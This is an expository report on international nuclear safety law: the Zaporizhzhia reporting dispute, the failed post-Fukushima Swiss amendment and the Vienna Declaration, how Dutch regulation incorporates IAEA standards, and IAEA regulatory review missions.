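In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. The Convention rests on the assumption that each plant has an operator, a regulator that can inspect it, and a state with jurisdiction over both. At Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian regulator could no longer enter the site.

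At the 2023 Review Meeting, Ukraine identified its reduced ability to meet its obligations as a Challenge. The Summary Report mentioned the armed conflict and a party that could only partially fulfil its commitments, but neither Russia nor the plant. Forty-one parties signed a protest, according to the UK government's *Ukraine* (2023). The text, in EEAS's *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), expressed regret that the Summary Report did not accurately reflect the discussions, which had taken place in every Country Group. (The EEAS is the European Union's diplomatic service.)

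By 2026, countries also disagreed about who could report on the plant. Russia claimed in its national report that the plant had passed to its jurisdiction. Euratom and 26 EU states rejected the claim, and eleven other countries, including Ukraine, Canada and Japan, supported them. Their statement, in EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), lists ten articles that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including those on regulatory inspection, staffing and emergency plans. The United States and Hungary signed the 2023 protest but are not named in the 2026 statement.

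In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), Britain made the separate legal argument that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant under Article 4, which obliges each party to implement the Convention within its national law. It argued that reporting by a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated a plant would undermine the whole peer review, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting.

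The Convention's definition of a nuclear installation supports the British position because it covers only plants under a party's own jurisdiction, and the UN General Assembly declared Russia's annexation of the region invalid in October 2022. But the Convention provides no body to apply the definition. The parties could only consult, and any statement in the Summary Report needed consensus among them, including Russia.

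The negotiations over that report were long and hard-fought, according to ENSI, and ended in agreement after Swiss mediation. The text records that one party could only partially fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation "as a result of armed conflict". A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on "ZNPP", the plant's usual abbreviation, and refers readers to their statements in the President's Report. The text does not state which country was entitled to report or who was responsible for the loss of control.

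The EU states welcomed the mention, which went further than anything in the 2023 report but fell well short of the rejection Britain had requested. Ukraine had submitted a full national report and asked other parties 276 questions, about one in twenty of the total. The problem it had raised as a Challenge in 2023 remained three years later because neither its regulator nor the other regulators at the meeting had the power to solve it.

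## Attempts to strengthen the Convention after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people had to leave their homes. At the 2008 Review Meeting, other parties to the Convention had urged Japan to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes. They had also criticised it for being slow to reform a reporting system that had produced falsified inspection data, according to documents Bloomberg obtained for *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. Flooding did most of the damage, so a review of earthquake safety might not have prevented the accident. But no other country had the power to make Japan act on the advice.

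Governments agreed on voluntary measures within six months of the accident. They did not settle a proposal to add a new legal duty to the Convention until 2015, when they adopted a political declaration instead.

### Voluntary measures, 2011 to 2015

The IAEA held a ministerial meeting in June 2011, and in September its members endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. Its twelve headings included safety assessments of existing plants, emergency preparedness, the Agency's standards and the international legal framework. States were to assess how their plants would withstand extreme natural hazards, and the Agency was to review its standards. The plan encouraged states to invite more review missions but did not require them to.

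Many countries did carry out the safety checks. By February 2015, nearly all parties with operating plants had completed or committed to them, according to a speech annexed to the *Summary Report* of that month's diplomatic conference. National regulators and operators had often started the checks before the plan existed, so the plan was only partly responsible for them.

The parties to the Convention held an Extraordinary Meeting in August 2012 to discuss the Fukushima accident and the treaty's effectiveness. Sixty-four of the 75 parties attended, according to the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012). They revised three guidance documents, on the review process (INFCIRC/571), national reports (INFCIRC/572), and procedure and finances (INFCIRC/573). The new guidance encouraged governments to refer to the IAEA standards in their reports. The parties also agreed that their next reports should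 cover upgrades against natural hazards more severe than those a plant was designed for, and measures to protect the regulator from undue influence.

The parties made further changes to the guidance in April 2014. Changing the guidance is quick because the parties can agree on new text at a meeting and apply it at once, without their parliaments' approval. But the guidance governs reports and meetings, and an operator can ignore it without breaking any rule.

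Meanwhile, the Agency revised its Safety Requirements. In March 2015 the Board of Governors approved amendments to five volumes, on the legal framework, safety assessment, site selection, and the design and operation of nuclear power plants. The revised volume on design requires that early or large releases of radioactive material be "practically eliminated", meaning that they must be physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

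### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland and Russia wanted to change the treaty itself, and both had submitted initial proposals by the time of the Extraordinary Meeting. The parties referred these to a working group. One early Swiss idea would have prevented the construction of more "Generation II" reactors, the broad class that includes most operating plants. It was dropped in early discussions because the term was ambiguous, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

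In December 2013 Switzerland formally proposed a new paragraph for Article 18, which covers design and construction. Its first sentence set the objectives of preventing accidents at nuclear power plants and, if one occurred, mitigating its effects and avoiding "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". Its second sentence stated that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to find and make "appropriate safety improvements".

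Most of the controversy was about the second sentence of the Swiss text. Article 6 already required reviews of older plants and reasonably practicable improvements to them, but it set no benchmark for the reviews. The Swiss text would have required reviewers to assess a reactor built in the 1970s against the same objectives as a new one, and the state to make appropriate improvements.

The amendment would not have closed every plant that fell short. It set objectives instead of numerical limits, and the word "appropriate" left room for judgement. It did not specify equipment, though an old plant might have needed better-protected emergency power or additional cooling. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* reports that some countries argued the technical consequences of such a duty were unclear. Their objection was reasonable, since the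 text did not define long-term contamination or indicate how much an operator would have to spend to avoid it.

However, the parties had already accepted a weaker version of almost the same wording. In their 2012 report, they stated that plants "should be designed, constructed and operated" to prevent accidents and avoid off-site contamination, without limiting this to long-term contamination, and that regulators should ensure that these objectives were applied to improvements at existing plants. The Swiss proposal changed "should" to "shall" and would have put the wording in a treaty rather than a meeting report. The dispute was therefore more about whether the safety objective should be legally binding than about the objective itself.

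### Article 32 and the risk of a two-tier treaty

Under Article 32 of the Convention, any party may propose an amendment. A Review Meeting or an Extraordinary Meeting can adopt it by consensus or, failing that, send it to a diplomatic conference by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The conference must make every effort to reach consensus. If it cannot, it may adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of all parties, including those absent.

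An adopted amendment has no legal force until three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then it binds only those that have ratified it. The maritime code has almost the opposite rule, under which parties that do not object are treated as having consented.

The Convention had 77 parties at the time, so a contested vote would have required 52 in favour. The 28 EU states and Switzerland could have supplied 29. Many of the other 23 would have had to come from countries without nuclear power plants, which ENSI expected to support the amendment. Such countries had an interest in the matter because nuclear accidents "know no boundaries", as Foo (2015) told the conference in *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*.

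Ratification was the greater obstacle. The amendment needed 58 ratifications, so twenty parties could have kept it out of force by not ratifying it. Even if it had come into force, the United States, with about 100 reactors, could have stayed under the old Article 18 without breaching the Convention. At Review Meetings, delegates would have examined some countries against the new duty and others against the old one. Director General Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, warned the conference that a "split, two tiered, two speed" regime would be "a clear loss".

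A stricter amendment might still have done some good even if only some states had ratified it. Their acceptance of a stricter duty would not have made reactors elsewhere less safe, and a country building its first plant might later have ratified the amendment too. But the states most likely to ratify it either had similar rules already or had no reactors, so the immediate gain in safety would have been small. An open split could also have damaged the goodwill on which the Convention depends, since it has no sanctions.

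### From the vote to the Declaration

At the Review Meeting that ended on 4 April 2014, two-thirds of the parties present and voting sent the Swiss proposal to a diplomatic conference. Bloomberg, citing unnamed diplomats, reported that American officials felt the Europeans had ambushed them by calling the vote.

Grossi chaired an informal working group that met eight times between July 2014 and February 2015. Fourteen states and the European Commission gave presentations. The group also discussed how the conference should make decisions, and participants favoured consensus. This was a political choice, since Article 32 permits a vote if consensus fails, and it meant that one determined opponent could block the amendment.

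Grossi concluded that the Swiss text could not gain consensus, so he drafted an alternative. The conference opened on 9 February 2015 with 71 parties attending. He presented the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety there as an outcome that all could accept, and the parties adopted it the same day, although Bloomberg had reported that the conference would last all week.

The IAEA reported that Grossi called the result "by and large" a good day for nuclear safety, while the nuclear policy analyst Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, judged that the attempt had failed. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, called the outcome a success, but Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quoted him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's own English text, he said instead that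 Switzerland would not have achieved its goal without the consent of the major nuclear countries.

### Why governments supported or opposed the amendment

Switzerland gave way on the amendment because it thought that winning the vote might not be enough. Wanner argued that forcing an amendment through would have been "counterproductive", since opponents could decline to ratify it, leaving many reactors outside the stricter rules. He attributed the resistance mainly to domestic politics, which would have prevented many governments from ratifying, and said many also feared the cost of upgrading old plants.

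The EU states had adopted similar objectives in July 2014 and wanted them to apply more widely. The German Environment Ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted* credits their unity with much of the conference's success. An amendment would have required little more of them, because EU law already bound them.

In *Diplomatic Conference on the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the American envoy, Kang (2015), defended the treaty's existing design. He argued that an incentive convention lets the parties update guidance immediately, without amending the text, and that they had done so in April 2014. He also said that American plants would complete most of their major post-Fukushima work by the end of 2016. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters that ratification would have distracted the parties from the effort to secure full participation (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment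 to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

The concern about delay was reasonable, because President Clinton had sent the original Convention to the Senate in May 1995 and the United States did not ratify it until 1999. But this concern does not fully explain the opposition, because the parties could have adopted the declaration for immediate use and the amendment for the longer term.

Press reports point to money and reputation as further motives. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the French utility EDF was spending about €10 billion ($13 billion) on added safety features for 59 reactors, or roughly $220 million per reactor. American utilities expected to spend about $3 billion on around 100 reactors, or roughly $30 million each. The French programme included a "hardened core" of protected equipment at each plant, while the Americans relied heavily on portable generators and reserve cooling. According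 to the same report, American officials feared that a stricter treaty would make the United States look less serious about safety.

According to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, the US delegation denied that cost was its reason and said its current upgrades were adequate. The cost estimates are rough, and higher spending does not prove that a plant is safer, but the estimates do suggest that American operators would have had reason to worry if other countries had treated the French programme as the standard for compliance.

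Russia gave a mainly diplomatic explanation. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*, Berdennikov (2015) welcomed that the parties had preserved the Convention's "integrity" and avoided a split. He argued that all participants would consistently carry out only what they had agreed by consensus. Russia had proposed its own changes to the Convention in 2012, so it cannot have objected to amending it in principle.

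The positions of China and India are less clear. Diplomats told Bloomberg in October 2014 that both had given the European initiative some support because new reactors cost less to adapt than old ones. After the conference, ENSI said that without the consent of China, India and the United States, the amendment would have left many reactors uncovered. China and India may have supported the objective but not the treaty obligation. A European diplomat gave a similar explanation for the opposition generally, calling it "a matter of national sovereignty" in *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*, a Reuters report carried by elEconomista.

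### The two texts compared

The table compares the Swiss proposal with the text in IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015), which has three numbered principles.

| Subject | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | "shall", in a treaty | "are to be", in principles that guide the parties "as appropriate" |
| Plants that must be built to the objective | All nuclear power plants | "New nuclear power plants" (Principle 1) |
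| Stages covered | Design and construction | Design, siting and construction |
| Long-term contamination outside the site | "avoiding" releases that cause it | "mitigating" possible releases that cause it |
| Early or very large releases | No separate mention | "avoiding" both |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" | Regular assessments to find improvements "oriented to meet" the objective (Principle 2) |
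| Improvements | "appropriate" | "reasonably practicable or achievable", and "in a timely manner" |
| IAEA standards | No mention | National rules are "to take into account" the relevant standards (Principle 3) |

Wanner considered the principles in some respects "even more specific" than the Swiss text. They are more specific about early and large releases and about regular safety assessments. They are weaker on long-term contamination, which the parties undertook only to mitigate unless the release is early or large, and on old plants. An operator can satisfy Principle 2 by assessing an old reactor and making practicable improvements, even if the reactor still falls well short of the objective for new ones.

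Principle 3 went beyond the Swiss proposal by naming the IAEA standards. Regulators have to consider the standards when writing national rules but need not follow them. The principle also refers to good practices from the Review Meetings.

A lawyer could argue that this commitment has some indirect legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaty interpreters must take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions adopted by consensus may be relevant to interpreting a treaty. The Vienna Declaration concerns how to implement the Convention, and the parties present adopted it by consensus. However, they chose a political text because they could not agree on a legal duty, and a court would hesitate to use the Declaration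 to read the rejected duty into the Convention.

### The binding version in the European Union

Article 8a of Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which the EU adopted in July 2014, made a similar objective binding on its member states. Their national rules must require nuclear installations to prevent accidents. If an accident occurs, installations must avoid early releases that leave too little time for emergency measures outside the plant, and large releases that would require protective measures without a limit in area or time.

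The objective in Article 8a applies in full to installations that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older ones, it is a reference for introducing reasonably practicable improvements in a timely way, including during periodic safety reviews. On existing plants, Article 8a is therefore closer to the Vienna Declaration than to the Swiss amendment. According to the German ministry, the conference incorporated the directive's objectives into the Declaration.

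The EU directive and the Vienna Declaration differ mainly in the consequences for a state that does not comply. EU member states had until August 2017 to bring their laws into line with the directive. If one fails to do so, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine. A state that disregards the Vienna Declaration faces, at most, critical questions at a Review Meeting.

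### What the Declaration changed

The clearest effect was on reporting. From the 2017 Review Meeting onwards, governments were to describe how they applied the principles and any improvements made or planned at existing plants. *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (Jammal, 2017) records that most parties that year said their national requirements already reflected the principles or would when they started a nuclear programme. A few mentioned technical problems and a lack of guidance on applying the principles to their existing reactors. The compromise had evidently not removed the uncertainty about old plants that some countries had criticised in the Swiss text.

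The parties also disagreed about how much attention future meetings should give the principles. Germany proposed amending INFCIRC/571 and INFCIRC/572 to refer to the Declaration. The plenary debate led to three break-out sessions, and Jammal suggested a small working group. The parties then reached consensus and reaffirmed that national reports should continue to cover the principles.

The Declaration appears to have had little effect on the IAEA standards. The parties asked the Agency's Commission on Safety Standards to consider incorporating the Declaration's technical elements. The Commission answered that the Safety Requirements already reflected them following a revision begun under the Action Plan.

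According to the 2023 *Summary Report*, all but one of the parties that operated nuclear power plants confirmed in their national reports that they reflected the principles. The remaining party explained in its presentation how it met them. The 2026 *Summary Report* devotes three sentences to the Declaration and finds "continued alignment" with it. The subject may have become routine, or the parties may no longer expect to learn much from it. Governments can also easily claim alignment by pointing to periodic safety assessments and practicable improvements that Articles 6 and 14 already required.

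The evidence that the Declaration caused plant upgrades is much weaker. EDF and the American utilities had planned their programmes and begun spending before February 2015, under pressure from their own regulators. Later work in the EU may have resulted more from Article 8a, which was binding. The German ministry claimed only that plants in many countries "could now be retrofitted" in line with the Declaration, and described this as each state's sovereign decision.

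Any effect of the Declaration would be easiest to detect in a country outside the EU that had old reactors and few plans to upgrade them in 2015. An order from its regulator that required additional work and cited the Declaration as a reason would be convincing evidence. A national report that lists an upgrade under the Declaration's principles is weaker evidence, because officials can list an upgrade there whatever prompted it.

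## How national law takes up the standards

Under the Vienna Declaration, national rules are to take the IAEA standards into account, but each government chooses how. It can name a standard in a law, copy the text into its own rules, make it a condition of a plant's licence, recommend it in official guidance, or use it as a benchmark when reviewing its existing rules. These options run roughly from the strongest legal effect to the weakest, though a licence condition can bind an operator as firmly as a regulation does, even if it covers only one plant.

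The Netherlands has used all five methods, largely for its only operating nuclear power plant, which the utility EPZ has run at Borssele since 1973. The government plans to build more plants. A country with one plant has good reason to adopt existing rules rather than write its own, so the Dutch case shows the methods clearly. Countries with large nuclear programmes may rely on them less.

### Naming a standard in law

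In 2004 two Dutch ministries made a set of IAEA standards binding with a single sentence. Article 1 of the *Regeling kwaliteitsborging kerncentrales* (2004), published in the Dutch official gazette, the Staatscourant, requires nuclear power plants to comply with the IAEA's 1996 code on quality assurance and twelve of its guides. The ministries left out the guides on research and development, which they did not see as a task for government, and on siting, which matters only for new plants.

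An annex lists the changes to the IAEA text, which include replacing "should" with "shall" in certain sections on inspection, purchasing and plant operation. The drafters considered doing this more widely but mostly kept the original wording. This was partly because they had added a sentence to the code under which the operator "shall" follow the guides unless it can justify that its own methods are at least as safe or that the guidance does not fit its plant. The IAEA also accepts equivalent measures, but a Dutch operator that departed from a guide without a justification would break the law.

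Other changes reflect Dutch policy or foreign experience. The IAEA code lets operators match their effort to the importance of each item (known as grading), whereas the Dutch version requires a sufficiently high general level of quality. A new clause on controlling organisational changes that could affect safety draws on the British regulator's experience. The ministries did not translate the IAEA text or print it in the gazette, because they considered it too long and expected only specialists to need it. They made it available at the nuclear inspectorate instead, which may suit operators but is inconvenient for citizens who want to know what the law requires.

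The regulation names the 1996 edition, so a later edition does not change an operator's duties until ministers amend the Dutch text. The IAEA replaced the code in 2006 and its successor in 2016. Dutch ministers took eight years to adopt the 1996 edition, even though ministerial regulations do not require a vote in parliament, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *National Report of the Netherlands for the 10th Review Meeting in 2026*.

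A law could instead refer to a standard "as revised from time to time", as the IAEA's assistance contracts do. The duties would then stay current, but an international body could change national law without any decision at home, and operators could face new requirements at short notice.

### Copying the text into national rules

A government that copies a standard can adapt it freely, as China did with its transport rules, and give operators a single document to follow. The Dutch design guides in Staatscourant's *Veiligheidsrichtlijnen ontwerp kerncentrales vastgesteld* (1999) have labels such as "Adaptation of IAEA Safety Guide", followed by the original guide's number.

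Small differences in wording can cause trouble later. One example is the Dutch Safety Requirements for new reactors, which the Netherlands issued in 2015 as official guidance, not regulation. The *Toelichtend Verslag Herziening Handreiking VOBK 2025* (2025), by the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, compares them with the IAEA originals. The paragraphs on the system that automatically protects the reactor match the IAEA text almost word for word, but the rule on the control room differs more. The table shows those differences in bold.

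| Element | IAEA design standard, Requirement 65 | Dutch Safety Requirements, rule 3.8 (1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic duty | A control room "shall be **provided**" | A control room "shall be **available**" |
| Normal running | Safe operation **"in all operational states, either automatically or manually"** | Safe operation, with **no mention** of states or of automatic control |
| Response | Staff can take **"measures"** | Staff can carry out **"procedures"** |
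| Events covered | **"anticipated operational occurrences"** and accidents | **Accidents only** |
| Result | A "safe state" | A **"controlled and"** safe condition |

Anticipated operational occurrences are faults that engineers expect during a plant's life, such as a loss of power from the grid. The Dutch rule omits them but adds the word "controlled". ANVS concluded that the Dutch and IAEA texts overlapped in substance and preferred the IAEA's. An applicant who had to satisfy both would still have needed to work out whether the differences mattered.

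A copied text also stays the same when the IAEA revises the original, so someone has to compare the two again. ANVS began that work in 2024, listing every Dutch rule in a table, tracing its origin and checking whether current IAEA standards covered it. Most of the rules were translations of German requirements from 2012, and many others came directly from the IAEA. ANVS deleted the rules that the IAEA standards covered adequately and kept those that added something. The new draft refers directly to the IAEA standards and has 42 pages, compared with 134 in the old document.

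### Conditions in a licence

A regulator can adapt a licence condition to a particular plant. ANVS did this for Borssele in December 2018, when it amended the plant's licence on its own initiative through the *Ambtshalve wijzigingsvergunning o.g.v. de Kernenergiewet verleend aan N.V. Elektriciteits-Produktiemaatschappij Zuid-Nederland* (2018). Condition B.6 obliges EPZ to comply with a list of Dutch nuclear safety rules adapted from IAEA standards. EPZ must follow the design rules on the list unless compliance cannot reasonably be required. It can run the plant according to modern operating rules but cannot rebuild a reactor from 1973 to a modern design.

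The design rules in the 2018 licence amendment included the Dutch version of NS-R-1, the IAEA's design requirements of 2000, even though the IAEA had replaced NS-R-1 in 2012 and revised the replacement in 2016. This may have mattered little in practice, because EPZ had to meet the design rules only where reasonable, and because it considered newer knowledge in its ten-yearly safety reviews.

ANVS updated the conditions on 28 April 2026. Its *Kernenergiewetbeschikking verleend aan N.V. Elektriciteits-Produktiemaatschappij Zuid-Nederland* (2026) replaced them with a standard set for nuclear installations, plus some specific to Borssele, and attached more modern IAEA standards. Foreign reviewers had suggested in 2023 that the Netherlands standardise its licence conditions and update them on time. ANVS first had to publish a draft for comment, and only one organisation, the anti-nuclear documentation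 centre Laka, responded. The final decision could be appealed to the country's highest administrative court until 9 June. A regulator with dozens of plants would have to repeat this procedure for each licence or find a way to amend the licences together.

### Official guidance

Guidance sets out what the regulator expects of applicants without creating a legal duty. The current guideline from ANVS, the Dutch nuclear regulator, covers the design and operation of all nuclear installations. ANVS's *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), the consultation draft, states that power plant design and operation "shall" follow the IAEA's SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) and SSR-2/2 (Rev. 1), but describes the guideline as "not legally binding". Applicants may take another approach if they demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, and Dutch law prevails if it conflicts with an IAEA standard.

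ANVS adopted the final guideline on 18 December 2025 and strengthened the guideline's legal position three months later with a policy rule (ANVS, 2026). The rule requires the regulator to apply the guideline when it assesses an application for a new installation. The regulator may also apply the guideline to changes at an existing installation, as far as nuclear safety requires. Under Dutch administrative law, an authority must follow its own policy rules unless special circumstances would make the consequences disproportionate. The rule therefore binds ANVS and not the applicant, but an applicant who ignores the guideline without offering something equivalent can expect a refusal.

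The policy rule is a temporary measure. In February 2026 the responsible ministry announced a change to the law that would let ANVS put the guideline's contents into a binding regulation. If that happens, IAEA requirements will have moved from advice to law in several steps, with their technical content largely unchanged.

The guideline handles revisions of IAEA requirements and Safety Guides differently. The draft names each requirements volume with its revision number, and the policy rule applies only to the 2025 guideline, so ANVS would have to update both the guideline and the rule to adopt a new edition. ANVS left out a list of the many Safety Guides because it thought one would be too hard to maintain. Its assessors can therefore use a new or revised guide as soon as the IAEA publishes it.

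### The standards as a benchmark

A government can also keep its own rules and ask the IAEA to compare them with its standards. In 2013 the Agency reviewed a draft of the Dutch Safety Requirements against five of its standards. According to ANVS, the Agency found that the draft met high safety standards but recommended adding requirements on subjects it did not fully cover. The Agency also gave advice on the document's structure. The Dutch authorities did not take up that advice until the revision that began in 2024, and they were not obliged to do so sooner.

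In their ten-yearly safety reviews, Dutch operators must take account of relevant developments. Under Article 4 of its policy rule, ANVS treats the guideline, and with it the IAEA standards, as a statement of those developments. EPZ must compare its Borssele plant with the guideline and the standards and look for reasonably achievable improvements, but it does not have to meet every standard.

A benchmark needs no legal amendment when the IAEA revises a standard, because reviewers can use the new edition. But past reviews go out of date. The IAEA has since revised or replaced all five standards it used in 2013, so a favourable finding from that year is weak evidence of conformity today.

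### The European directives

Euratom directives limit EU member states' choice among these methods by requiring them to put certain rules into national law. Directive 2009/71/Euratom covers the safety of nuclear installations. Its duties on the legal framework, the regulator and the licence holder resemble those in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the EU can enforce them. Both the original directive and the version amended in 2014 leave most technical requirements to the member states. The Netherlands implements the directive through a ministerial regulation.

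The Basic Safety Standards Directive (2013/59/Euratom) is much more specific. It covers radiation protection for workers, patients and the public, and overlaps heavily with GSR Part 3, the IAEA's requirements on the same subject. Both drew on the 2007 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent scientific body.

The directive's legal dose limits for workers are slightly stricter than the limits in GSR Part 3. GSR Part 3 allows an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The directive normally limits the dose to 20 mSv every year. National authorities may authorise up to 50 mSv a year only in special circumstances or for situations specified in national law, and the five-year average must still not exceed 20 mSv a year.

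The Dutch decree that implements the directive has been in force since 6 February 2018. ANVS left GSR Part 3 out of the requirements in its draft guideline because Dutch law already covered the content. A Dutch hospital can therefore follow most of the IAEA's radiation protection rules without consulting the IAEA's text. If the IAEA changes those rules, member states would not have to follow the changes until the EU amended the directive. The 2013 directive replaced one from 1996, so an amendment may take a long time.

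### The Western European reference levels

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), a voluntary body of national regulators, fills some of the technical gaps that the directives leave. It published its first reference levels for existing reactors between 2006 and 2008. All its members agree on the levels, and each is expected to implement them in its own country. The levels have no legal force of their own, but regulators can check one another's rules against them.

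Many IAEA requirements leave a quantity unspecified because they have to suit every country and every type of reactor. The table follows three of these requirements through WENRA's levels to the Dutch draft guideline of 2025.

| Subject | IAEA standards | WENRA reference level | Dutch draft guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time after a fault before operators must act | "sufficiently long" | 30 minutes, with any exception justified | 30 minutes, with any exception justified |
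| Supplies kept at the plant | Enough until staff no longer need them or can replenish them | Enough until the operator can count on outside supplies | At least 72 hours, with a target of 7 days |
| External hazards, such as floods, that the design must withstand | No specific minimum frequency | Events expected no more than once in 10,000 years | Events expected no more than once in 10,000 years |

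WENRA's 30-minute period gives regulators a common test. A designer must show that automatic or passive systems can keep the plant safe for that long, or explain why staff must step in earlier. WENRA also left open how long supplies must last, and the Dutch regulator set a target of seven days. The regulator will not ask for further improvement from an operator that meets it.

In 2014, after the Fukushima accident, WENRA revised its reference levels, which are a voluntary agreement among regulators. The Netherlands adopted most of the changes in its guidance and in a 2017 regulation. ANVS put the rest into the Borssele licence in 2018, which made them enforceable against the operator, EPZ. EPZ had six months to propose a plan with a reasonable timetable, and had to comply once the approved period ended.

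WENRA also influences the IAEA's standards. According to ANVS, this influence has been large since Fukushima, and most of WENRA's reference levels now correspond to IAEA requirements. Western European regulators can therefore help to write a regional rule, promote it at the IAEA, and later cite the IAEA text as an international consensus. Countries outside the region may receive rules that began as a Western European agreement.

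### Drafting help and countries new to nuclear power

A country planning its first nuclear plant has no old rules to protect, but it may have few lawyers or engineers who can write new ones. The IAEA runs a legislative assistance programme for such countries, covering both its standards and the nuclear treaties. According to Tonhauser, more than 100 member states had received help in drafting national laws by 2009. This figure shows wide demand, but not how many of the drafts became law or how many dealt with nuclear safety rather than subjects such as liability or safeguards.

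Viet Nam is a recent example. Its National Assembly decided in November 2024 to restart the Ninh Thuan nuclear power project, and the country adopted a new Law on Atomic Energy in 2025. *Viet Nam reaffirms commitment to peaceful nuclear energy development*, an article in the official newspaper Nhan Dan, reports strong support from the IAEA and partner countries for Viet Nam's work on staff, infrastructure and international cooperation. The article does not explain which parts of the law follow IAEA standards.

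Newcomers could also adopt the rules of the country that sells them the reactor. This saves work, since the design already has to meet those rules, but it makes comparison with a rival design harder. The Netherlands had a related problem when South Korean, American and French vendors assessed their reactors against its 2015 requirements, which were based on German rules. The assessments showed that some requirements were unclear and some no longer reflected the state of the art. Vendors everywhere know the IAEA standards, so they are a convenient common reference for a country that has not yet chosen a supplier.

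### Adoption on paper and the capacity to enforce

A legislature can give a regulator good rules and full powers of inspection and enforcement in a single law, but to use them the regulator needs engineers who can assess a safety case, inspectors who know the plant, and a government that will accept a shutdown.

Copying the IAEA standards can make this work harder, because many of them set goals and accept equivalent measures. An inspector can check whether a plant has 72 hours of diesel fuel by looking at the tanks and the rate of use. But the regulator must be able to understand and challenge the analysis to judge whether operators have a "sufficiently long" time to respond, or whether an unusual design is as safe as the one in a guide. A regulator with few specialists may do better with fixed numbers, even if they suit some plants badly.

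Viet Nam acknowledged some of these needs at the 2026 Review Meeting of the Convention. According to Nhan Dan, it still had to develop a method for assessing safety culture and complete its national network for monitoring environmental radiation, and it planned to strengthen its capacity for safety assessment and inspection. Bangladesh, another newcomer, left questions unanswered at that meeting, perhaps also because it was short of staff, or because it coordinated poorly or was reluctant to answer.

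Established regulators are also under pressure. ANVS started a separate programme in 2024 to handle proposals for new reactors without neglecting its existing work. The number of IAEA requirements in a country's regulations is weak evidence of its regulator's capacity. Inspection findings, delayed or refused licences, and the number of staff who can question a vendor's calculations would be better evidence.

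## Review missions that test national rules against the standards

At a state's request, the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) sends a team of foreign regulators to compare the country's laws, regulations and regulatory practice with the standards. The team spends about two weeks on the review and reports where they fall short. The first IRRS mission took place in 2006.

### From request to report

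According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), a government normally requests a mission two to three years ahead and agrees the scope with the Agency. A full mission covers ten core subjects, including the government's responsibilities and the regulator's independence, staffing, licensing, inspection, enforcement and drafting of regulations. The state may ask to leave out particular agencies, facilities or activities. If it leaves out more than minor, low-risk items, the Agency offers a limited-scope mission instead.

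The state's choice has limits. Staff at the NRC, the American regulator, considered a mission that would look only at new technologies, such as small modular reactors and advanced fuels. The IAEA replied that missions review types of facility and activity, not selected technologies, and that it could not support the idea, as Gavrilas reported in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (2024). (She was the NRC's executive director for operations.)

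Before the visit, the regulator assesses itself by answering sets of questions based on the standards. The questions cover both whether a rule exists and whether the regulator applies it. The self-assessment can take nine months or longer. The regulator then drafts an action plan for the gaps it found and sends everything to the team at least two months before the mission. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the visit.

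The team typically has 12 to 21 members, including a senior regulator who leads it. The IAEA selects the members in consultation with the host country, and none may come from that country. They read documents, interview officials, and watch the host's inspectors at work in places such as power plants and hospitals. They also talk to licence holders, preferably without the host's regulator present. The leader explains at the start that the mission is not an inspection or an audit.

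The host may correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot change the agreed findings. This gives the reviewers more independence than reviewers have under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, where the country under review takes part in the consensus on its own report. However, the IRRS team leader should ensure that recommendations to the government are "realistically achievable", which could discourage a team from asking for an unpopular law or a much larger budget.

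The IAEA publishes the final report after 90 days unless the host asks it not to, but many hosts publish it sooner. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) shows that the report on Japan's early 2026 mission was online within a week of Japan receiving it.

### Recommendations and suggestions

A team must make a recommendation whenever it finds that the arrangements for meeting one of the IAEA's Safety Requirements are missing, incomplete or poorly implemented, and its report must cite the requirement concerned. A suggestion is an idea for improvement where the state has not clearly failed to meet a requirement. It can be based on a requirement or a Safety Guide.

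Recommendations are worded as things the regulator or government "should" do, and suggestions as things it "should consider" doing. This is confusing because in the standards themselves, "should" marks the advice in the guides. Neither recommendations nor suggestions are binding, and the national authorities decide whether to act on them.

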